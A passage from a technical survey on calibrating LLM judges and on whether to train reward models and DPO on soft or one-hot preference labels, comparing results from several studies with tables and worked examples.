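| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average gap between the probability and the win rate was 0.12 for the stated probabilities and 0.27 for the token probabilities. These averages weight every row equally, and Landesberg doesn't report how many pairs were in each row. Most token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps were about 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting by the number of pairs would probably raise their average gap.

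The study doesn't measure discrimination for either method, but the table gives some indication of it. When the token probability was in one of the two outer ranges, the favoured answer won 61% to 69% of the time. In the ranges next to the middle, it won only 36% to 43% of the time. For stated probabilities, the figures were 76% to 88% and 46% to 59%. Both methods seem to have separated more reliable choices from less reliable ones, and the stated probabilities may have picked the winner more often. Without the counts, it's impossible to say how large or certain these differences are.

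The two studies agree about calibration, as stated confidence also had a lower error than the one-order probability in 10 of Badshah and colleagues' 12 combinations, with one tie. The studies asked their judges different questions, which may be why they seem to differ on whether a stated number can identify doubtful verdicts. Badshah's judges rated their confidence in a verdict they gave in the same reply, and a model can easily write 0.9 every time. Landesberg's judge had to express its choice as a number, so it couldn't give the same number for every pair without ignoring the candidates.

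The judges may also have differed in ability. Landesberg used GPT-5 for the main test of pairwise judging but doesn't name the judge in the confidence comparison. Asking the same judge both questions about the same pairs would show how much the wording matters. For now, when token probabilities aren't available, the results support asking the judge for the probability that A is better and checking that its answers vary with its accuracy.

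The ranges a judge writes can also be too narrow. In another part of the study, the judge scored single answers and gave a 95% interval for each score, but only 74% of the intervals contained the reference score. The wider intervals still helped identify prompts on which a better judge would improve the choice, so a badly calibrated range can be useful for deciding where to spend money on checking.

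### What the abstention guarantee covers

Badshah and colleagues present a theorem that the share of wrong verdicts among those SCOPE accepts will stay at or below the chosen limit, such as 10%. The theorem assumes that the labelled and new pairs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Random samples from the same source meet this condition.

The guarantee limits the average error over many possible labelled sets and new pairs, so the error at a particular threshold can be higher. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful and safe replies, Qwen2.5-7B's accepted verdicts were wrong 9.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points between random splits, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. The error can also be higher for some kinds of question. For example, an overall error of 10% could combine 5% on chat with 25% on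 mathematics.

Exchangeability is also not enough to prove the theorem. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs whatever the entropy. Every accepted verdict then has a 20% chance of being wrong, so the system should accept nothing. But the judge will be correct on all ten of the lowest-entropy labelled pairs about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Ten correct verdicts earn the one point that the rule requires, so the system will sometimes set a threshold and accept verdicts that are wrong 20% of the time. The proof wrongly treats the new pair as interchangeable with the labelled ones after the threshold has been chosen, although only the labelled pairs influenced that choice.

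This flaw had little effect in the main experiments. With 1,000 labelled pairs per benchmark and a limit of 10%, the average error was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge. Entropy separated good verdicts from bad ones there, so lucky runs had less influence on the threshold. The method is a well-tested way to set a threshold, but it doesn't guarantee that every judge will stay within the error limit.

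Moving a threshold to a different benchmark does more damage. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B with the same 10% limit.

| Labelled pairs | New pairs | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | MT-Bench | 50.6% | 10.0% |
| RewardBench | MT-Bench | 98.0% | 19.3% |
| RewardBench | RewardBench | 98.2% | 9.8% |
| MT-Bench | RewardBench | 67.4% | 3.5% |

RewardBench is easier for this judge, so a threshold set there is too loose for MT-Bench and accepts too many errors. A threshold set on MT-Bench is too strict for RewardBench and rejects verdicts that would have been safe to accept. A developer who sets a threshold on a public benchmark and applies it to harder questions from users could easily get twice the intended error rate.

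"Wrong" here means that the judge disagreed with the human label, and labels contain mistakes. To test the effect of such mistakes, the researchers randomly reversed some labels before setting the threshold. With 10% reversed, Qwen2.5-14B accepted 13.7% of MT-Bench pairs instead of 50.6%, and with 20% reversed it accepted none. Reversing a tenth of the labels makes about a tenth of the correct verdicts look wrong, which uses up the whole 10% allowance. Random mistakes therefore make the system too cautious. Mistakes the judge shares with the raters, such as favoring longer answers, would have the opposite effect, because they make wrong verdicts look correct.

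The method doesn't need many labels. With 200 labelled pairs, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 23.4% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with 24.8% when it had 1,000.

### Rescaling the probabilities

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct overconfidence. The researcher divides the log-odds of every preference by a single number, T, chosen to minimize error on labelled pairs. Sampling at temperature T uses the same arithmetic, but the purpose here is to make the judge's probabilities match its accuracy.

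For a judge that gives a probability of 0.97 to choices that are right 73% of the time, T would be about 3.5. The log-odds of 0.97 are 3.48, and dividing by 3.5 gives log-odds of 0.99, or a probability of 0.73. The same T turns 0.80 into 0.60 and 0.999 into 0.88.

Temperature scaling a single reading doesn't change the winner or the order of the verdicts from most to least certain, so accuracy and AUROC stay the same. It also can't remove position bias, which adds to the log-odds instead of multiplying them, so the researcher should deal with the order of the candidates as well. It can't fix the token probabilities in Landesberg's table either, where A won more often at a probability of 0.31 than at 0.69.

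More flexible methods have the same limit if they keep the scores in the same order. Landesberg applied isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never goes down, to the separate scores of five judges. This raised the scores' correlation with the reference scores by about 23% on average, but the quality of the answers the judges selected hardly changed, because the same answer usually still had the highest score.

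### Reading the judge's internal activations

A judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may contain information about its reliability that doesn't appear in the verdict. Radharapu and colleagues trained linear probes to extract it. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to estimate the chance that the verdict is right. The procedure has four steps:

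1. Have the judge reason, describe its uncertainty in words and give a verdict.
2. Record the activations at the last token.
3. Fit the weights on labelled pairs to minimise the Brier score, without changing the judge.
4. Choose the layer of the model whose probe works best on held-out pairs.

They trained the probes on PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), which includes pairs labeled by human preference and pairs with a correct answer. The table shows the expected calibration error on held-out PPE pairs with a correct answer and on two benchmarks not used in training. The "ten samples" columns use the share of ten verdicts that agreed with the majority as the confidence.

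| Test set | Llama 70B, stated | Llama 70B, ten samples | Llama 70B, probe | Qwen 32B, stated | Qwen 32B, ten samples | Qwen 32B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probes had the lowest error on PPE and JudgeBench and used about a tenth as much computation as sampling, but they did worse than both alternatives on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probes give cautious estimates, while stated confidence is usually high, which happens to suit an easy benchmark. A probe trained on harder pairs may also underestimate how often the judge is right on easier ones. Like the threshold in SCOPE, a probe needs labelled pairs that resemble the ones it will be used on.

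The study compares the probes with stated confidence and with two methods that use repeated samples, but not with answer-token probabilities. It also focuses on calibration, so it does not establish whether a probe identifies wrong verdicts better than an order-averaged probability does. Using a probe requires access to the judge's activations, which most commercial judges do not provide.

### Correcting different kinds of pairs separately

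A single correction can leave large errors in particular groups of pairs. If a judge is overconfident when it prefers the longer answer and underconfident when it prefers the shorter one, lowering its confidence on every pair reduces the error in the first group but increases it in the second. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* introduces CaLLM, a method that looks for such groups and corrects the probabilities in each one separately.

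Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change which answer wins. Suppose a judge gives the longer answer a probability of 0.60 on 100 pairs, but people prefer it on only 45 of them. The correction lowers the probability to 0.45, so the shorter answer now wins, and the judge is right on 55 pairs instead of 45. If the corrected probability p is accurate, each changed verdict adds |2p − 1|, or 0.10 here, to the expected number of correct verdicts. The paper proves that overall accuracy rises when these gains exceed the remaining calibration error.

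CaLLM starts with the judge's stated probability that the first answer is better and an embedding of each answer, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. A program trained on labelled pairs uses this probability and the difference between the two embeddings to search for patterns in the judge's errors. The researcher doesn't have to name the groups in advance, but adding them explicitly reduced the errors further.

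The main experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, on five sets of pairs. CaLLM raised accuracy by about 4.6 points on average. It also reduced the calibration errors linked to position, length and model family by a median of 64%, 60% and 46%, respectively. Results were weaker with few labels. On MT-Bench, which had only 709 comparisons, the error linked to position was still 13.4% after CaLLM.

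Some of the extra accuracy may not come from correcting the judge. A program trained on embeddings of both answers and thousands of human choices can learn some of what people prefer without the judge's probability, as a small reward model would. Training the same program without that probability would show how much the probability contributes. CaLLM also needs human labels for training, which a developer may have chosen an off-the-shelf judge to avoid. But it needs only a written number from the judge, so it also works with GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 3 models.

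## Whether to train on soft labels or one-hot labels

The judge's preference for the first flea summary, averaged over both orders, was 0.610. A developer who wants to train a model on this pair can use the soft label [0.610, 0.390] or round it to the one-hot label [1, 0].

### How a label trains a reward model

A reward model reads a post and one summary and gives the summary a score. For each training pair, the software subtracts the second summary's score from the first's to get a gap, s. The logistic function σ(s) turns the gap into the reward model's own probability that the first summary is better. The cross-entropy loss compares that with the judge's probability, q:

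L = −[q ln σ(s) + (1 − q) ln(1 − σ(s))]

The gradient of this loss with respect to the gap is σ(s) − q. When it is negative, training widens the gap, and when it is positive, training narrows it. It is zero when σ(s) = q, so the loss is lowest at

s = ln(q/(1 − q))

With a soft label of q = 0.610, the gap settles at ln(0.610/0.390), or about 0.45. If other training has already widened it to 2, the gradient is 0.88 − 0.61 = 0.27, and training on this pair narrows it. With the one-hot label, q is 1 and the gradient is σ(s) − 1, which is −0.39 at a gap of 0.45 and −0.12 at a gap of 2. This gradient is negative for every gap, so training on this pair alone keeps widening the gap without limit.

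A real reward model learns from many pairs at once, and the gradients from conflicting one-hot labels partly cancel. Suppose people prefer the same kind of summary on 61 of 100 similar pairs. Their one-hot labels give an average gradient of σ(s) − 0.61, so the gap again settles at 0.45. The same would happen if each label were one verdict sampled from the judge with the summaries in random order. Rounding the judge's probabilities removes this effect, because a judge that gives 0.61 on all 100 pairs produces 100 identical labels.

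The size of the gap between two outputs' scores matters in the next stage, when reinforcement learning trains a language model to earn high scores. A penalty of strength β discourages the model from moving far from its starting version. In theory, the best balance between high scores and a low penalty multiplies the starting version's odds between two outputs by e^(gap/β). If every gap were half as large, halving β would give the same result. A developer can therefore adjust β to correct for labels that are uniformly too weak, but not for labels that are too weak on some pairs and too strong on others.

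### The case for one-hot labels

A one-hot label needs only a winner, so a developer can get one from GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3, which return no probabilities. It also suits direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of training a language model on pairs without a separate reward model, because standard DPO expects a winner and a loser. Some training services also accept only one-hot labels. *RA-DPO* (2026), a study of detecting sexist text, notes that OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning accepts neither soft targets nor weights for individual examples.

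One-hot labels can produce large gains. In *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), GPT-4o picked the winners in a dataset of 80,000 queries. DPO on those labels raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult instructions, from 18.3 to 51.9. The study did not test soft labels, so it doesn't show which kind works better.

A developer can also discard doubtful pairs. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes an attempt to make a small Qwen3 model's writing sound less artificial. The judge chose the same candidate in both orders on 307 of 382 pairs, and only those pairs went into the preference data. After DPO on 89 of them, the model won 18 of 24 held-out comparisons with its earlier version, lost 2 and tied 4. The filter, which would drop the flea pair, makes some use of the judge's confidence without needing probabilities.

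One-hot labels also avoid passing on a weak judge's underconfidence. Suppose a judge picks the better kind of summary on 80 of 100 similar pairs but never gives its choice a probability above 0.55. Its soft labels average 0.53 for the better kind, and the gap settles at 0.12. Its one-hot labels average 0.80, and the gap settles at 1.39, which corresponds to the judge's 80% accuracy.

### LLaMA-7B's weak preferences

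Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) encountered weak labels of this kind in *RLCD*. Their method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, gives a model two opposite prompts, such as one for a harmless reply and one for a harmful one, and labels the output from the first prompt the winner without using a judge. For comparison, they reproduced the labelling method of Constitutional AI with LLaMA-7B, a small pretrained model from Meta, as the judge.

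In one example, both replies helped a user damage someone's reputation, and LLaMA-7B gave them probabilities of 0.422 and 0.577. About 60% of its labels showed a weaker preference than that. The reward model trained on these soft labels also had very weak preferences. On pairs labelled by people, it gave the reply they preferred an average probability of 0.492 for harmlessness and 0.508 for helpfulness.

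Yang and colleagues then rounded the labels to one-hot and trained again. They compared the soft and one-hot versions separately with RLCD, using GPT-4 to judge 1,000 examples per test. The table shows how often each beat RLCD.

| Test | Soft labels | One-hot labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 15.2% | 14.7% |
| Helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| Helpfulness | 14.6% | 12.5% |
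| Story outlines | 21.5% | 28.7% |

The version trained on rounded labels scored clearly higher on story outlines and slightly lower on the other tasks, though the lower scores could be due to chance. The rounded and soft-label versions were never compared directly. RLCD beat both by a wide margin, so rounding did not fix the problems with LLaMA-7B's labels.

One likely reason is that many of the labels favoured the wrong reply. On harmlessness, the soft-label reward model agreed with people on only 35.6% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Rounding strengthens both correct and incorrect labels, so when a judge's probabilities are close to 50%, it can help if they usually favour the right reply and do harm if they don't.

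RLCD uses one-hot labels, but its success is not evidence for them either, because its pairs were also different. Yang and colleagues did have the judge relabel RLCD's own pairs. RLCD's original labels led to the better output in 76% to 89% of comparisons when LLaMA-7B was the judge, and in 36% to 55% when LLaMA-30B was, so a better judge removed most of the difference. They did not test rounding LLaMA-30B's labels, because those were already much closer to 0 and 1.

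### Soft and clamped labels in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a judge of up to 52 billion parameters. When the judge answered without a chain of thought, soft labels gave much better results than one-hot labels. They suspect this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, which LLaMA-7B's were not.

After a chain of thought, nearly all the labels were close to 0 or 1, so Bai and colleagues clamped them, which means replacing any probability outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. For a judge that gives its choice 0.99, clamping has this effect:

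| Range | Label | Gap at which training settles |
|---|---|---|
| No clamping | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 20–80% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 40–60% | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Clamping to 20–80% improved the results slightly, and clamping to 40–60% improved them further, so Bai and colleagues used the narrower range for their main results. Without clamping, the trained models gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues reported all of these findings qualitatively, without win rates for soft, one-hot or clamped labels, so the size of the differences is unknown.

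The success of the 40–60% range does not show that the judge's confidence was useful. If nearly every label starts close to 0 or 1, nearly every label ends up at 0.40 or 0.60, so the labels record which output won but give nearly every pair the same small margin. The benefit must then have come mostly from keeping the margin small.

Clamping may have helped partly because the reward model was also trained on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. It applied only to the harmlessness labels, so it would have reduced the weight of harmlessness relative to helpfulness. Bai and colleagues had seen overtrained models become too harsh or add stock reassurances to most replies, and a lower weight on harmlessness could make both less likely.

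### Training results from RLAIF

Lee and colleagues trained reward models on soft labels, then used them to train language models. Human evaluators compared these models' outputs with those of a baseline trained without reinforcement learning. For harmless dialogue, the evaluators instead judged whether each reply was harmless, and 64% of the baseline's replies were.

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
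|---|---|---|
| Summaries, wins over baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Summaries, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, wins over baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue, harmless replies | 88% | 76% |

These results show that a reward model trained on soft AI labels can be as useful as one trained on human choices. Lee and colleagues report no run with the same AI labels rounded to one-hot, so we can't tell whether the labels had to be soft. The human labels were one-hot, so they differed from the AI labels in both source and form.

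The labels for summaries may not have been very soft. PaLM 2 wrote a rationale before choosing, and if that pushed its probabilities toward 0 or 1 as much as it did GPT-4o's, most labels would have been close to 0, 0.5 or 1 after averaging over the two orders of the summaries. Such labels are almost the same as one-hot labels with ties. The harmlessness labels were probably softer, because their prompt didn't ask for a rationale.

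Comparing soft and one-hot labels by reward-model accuracy alone could lead to choosing the wrong one. In the earlier comparison of two prompts, the prompt that led to the better summariser also led to the less accurate reward model. Accuracy depends only on which summary gets the higher score, whereas reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap between the scores.

Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. During training, the judge gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 10 for every new output, and the reward is the average rating weighted by those probabilities. With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when a reward model had learned from the same judge's pairwise labels. Part of the gain may be because a reward model learns from the starting model's outputs and becomes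 less reliable as training changes those outputs.

### Soft labels without a reward model

In DPO, the language model being trained also serves as the reward model. An output's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the starting version. If h is the preferred output's score minus the other's, the loss for a one-hot label is −ln σ(h).

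The simplest way to use a soft label is to put h into the cross-entropy loss, which gives a method called conservative DPO. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different loss, in which q is the judge's probability for the candidate it prefers:

L = −ln σ((2q − 1)h)

The formula comes from replacing each output's probability with a weighted geometric average of both outputs' probabilities. The factor 2q − 1 is 1 at q = 1, which gives ordinary DPO, and 0 at q = 0.5, where the pair has no effect. For the flea pair it is 0.22. The table shows how strongly that pair pushes the gap up under each loss.

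| Current gap | DPO, one-hot | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.27 | 0.09 |

Conservative DPO stops at 0.45 and reverses any larger gap. Geometric DPO starts just as gently but keeps widening the gap.

The study compares the three losses using labels from the same judge. PaLM 2-L compared each pair in both orders. The researchers used its averaged probabilities as soft labels and rounded them to get one-hot labels. Most soft labels in the existing datasets were between 0.95 and 1, where rounding changes little, so the researchers built new pairs whose outputs were closer in quality. They also made two versions of a planning dataset with few or no high-confidence labels. The next table shows how often outputs from the trained model, PaLM 2-XS, beat outputs from PaLM 2-L.

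| Dataset | DPO, one-hot | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Planning | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Planning, skewed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Planning, stairs | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

Geometric DPO beat one-hot DPO on all six datasets, by 1.5 to 2.7 points. Conservative DPO used the same soft labels but lost to one-hot DPO on five of them, once by 16 points. How the loss used the probabilities therefore mattered more than whether the labels were soft.

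Conservative DPO was nevertheless the best of the three at predicting which output PaLM 2-L would prefer. The study explains this as a mismatch between modelling preferences and writing. When the model writes, it produces its most probable output. If a mediocre kind of output is common in the training data, the model's probabilities have to change a lot before a better kind becomes more probable, and conservative DPO stops that change early.

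Geometric DPO also avoids the problem of underconfident labels. On the planning data, it worked best with β = 0.3, while DPO worked best with 0.1. At the start of training, a pair's effect under geometric DPO is proportional to β(2q − 1), so with these values it is larger than under DPO when q is above 0.67. Clear pairs therefore have more effect than they do under DPO and only doubtful pairs have less, so the soft labels don't weaken training on every pair.

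The experiment's main weakness is that PaLM 2-L labelled the pairs, wrote the baseline outputs and judged the results. The gains show that the trained model learned PaLM 2-L's preferences better, but people might not have noticed a two-point improvement.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat this test with a newer off-the-shelf judge. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) comes closest. It keeps the one-hot winner but multiplies the pair's whole loss by 2q − 1, so the flea pair would get 22% of the weight of a pair the judge was certain about. Training with these weights did better than training on the same judge's winners without weights, and also better than training on human labels.

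Training on only the 30% of pairs where the judge was most confident also beat using all of them. However, Afzali and colleagues had fine-tuned their judges, which were tiny models, on human choices, so the judges' confidence was probably more informative than an off-the-shelf judge's. A reward model scored the results instead of people, and each result comes from a single run.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that even the soft label may be wrong. During training, their method moves each label against the model's current preference by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where q is the label and ρ sets the amount of caution. With ρ = 0.1, a label of 0.90 can fall to 0.81, which lowers the gap at which training settles from 2.20 to 1.42. The flea label can fall from 0.61 to 0.46, which is below one half, so training settles at a gap of zero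 and treats the pair as a tie.

The test used a public-health planning task, with labels that came from asking GPT-4o-mini about each pair ten times. With those labels unchanged, ordinary DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and the cautious method won 35.3%. With 30% reversed preferences mixed in, ordinary DPO won 45.0% and the cautious method won 63.9%. Caution helps when the labels are bad but worsens performance when they are good, so a developer needs some human labels to check how good the model's labels are.

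Choosing the winning output more accurately can matter as much as estimating confidence more accurately. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) compares DPO on a judge's written verdicts with DPO on labels that a probe reads from the judge's internal activations. The probe's labels gave better results in four of five cases and equal results in the fifth, but training the probe required human labels.

Soft labels have a clearer advantage in research on classification, but there the labels come from several people. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports that models trained on the spread of human votes were at least as accurate as models trained on the majority answer, matched the spread more closely and started to overfit later. The uncertainty in a judge model's probabilities may not be as useful as disagreement among people. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning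 and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) found that models trained on human soft labels for images of handwritten digits were uncertain about the same images as people, unlike models trained on synthetic labels.

A developer whose judge doesn't provide log-probabilities can also make soft labels from ratings. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes taking the softmax of the two candidates' scores, as earlier variants of DPO do. The resulting label depends heavily on the rating scale. Ratings of 7 and 6 out of 10 give a label of 0.73, but the same ratings written as 70 and 60 out of 100 give 0.99995, which is practically one-hot.

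### What AI developers use now

The developers that publish their methods have largely moved from fixed sets of labelled pairs to judges that write assessments during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, summarise three such systems:

- DeepSeek-V4 has no separate reward model that outputs a score. The model in training judges outputs itself, in writing, with a rubric.
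- Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, compares pairs of its own outputs against a rubric.
- Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and then ranks the candidates in a tournament of two-way comparisons.

None of the three reports states whether the judge's scores are calibrated. Moonshot lists better handling of uncertainty as future work for Kimi K2. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds GLM-5 and Qwen3 to the models trained with written criteria, but notes that developers often document these practices only partly.

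A tournament among candidate outputs can recover some of the information about strength of preference that one-hot labels omit. Each comparison gives only a winner, but a candidate that beats 12 of 15 others scores well above one that beats 8. This takes many more runs of the judge than reading one probability, but it works with any judge that can name a winner.

Agnihotri and Kapoor instead use a probability as the reward. Their judge, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an added component trained to make decisions, gives the probability that a single answer is correct. They average this probability over both orders of the options and calibrate it with 1,024 labelled answers. Training on this reward raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the reward came from the answer key. When they trained only on problems that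 Qwen3-1.7B mostly failed, accuracy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the answer key. On those problems, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28, although only 17% were correct.
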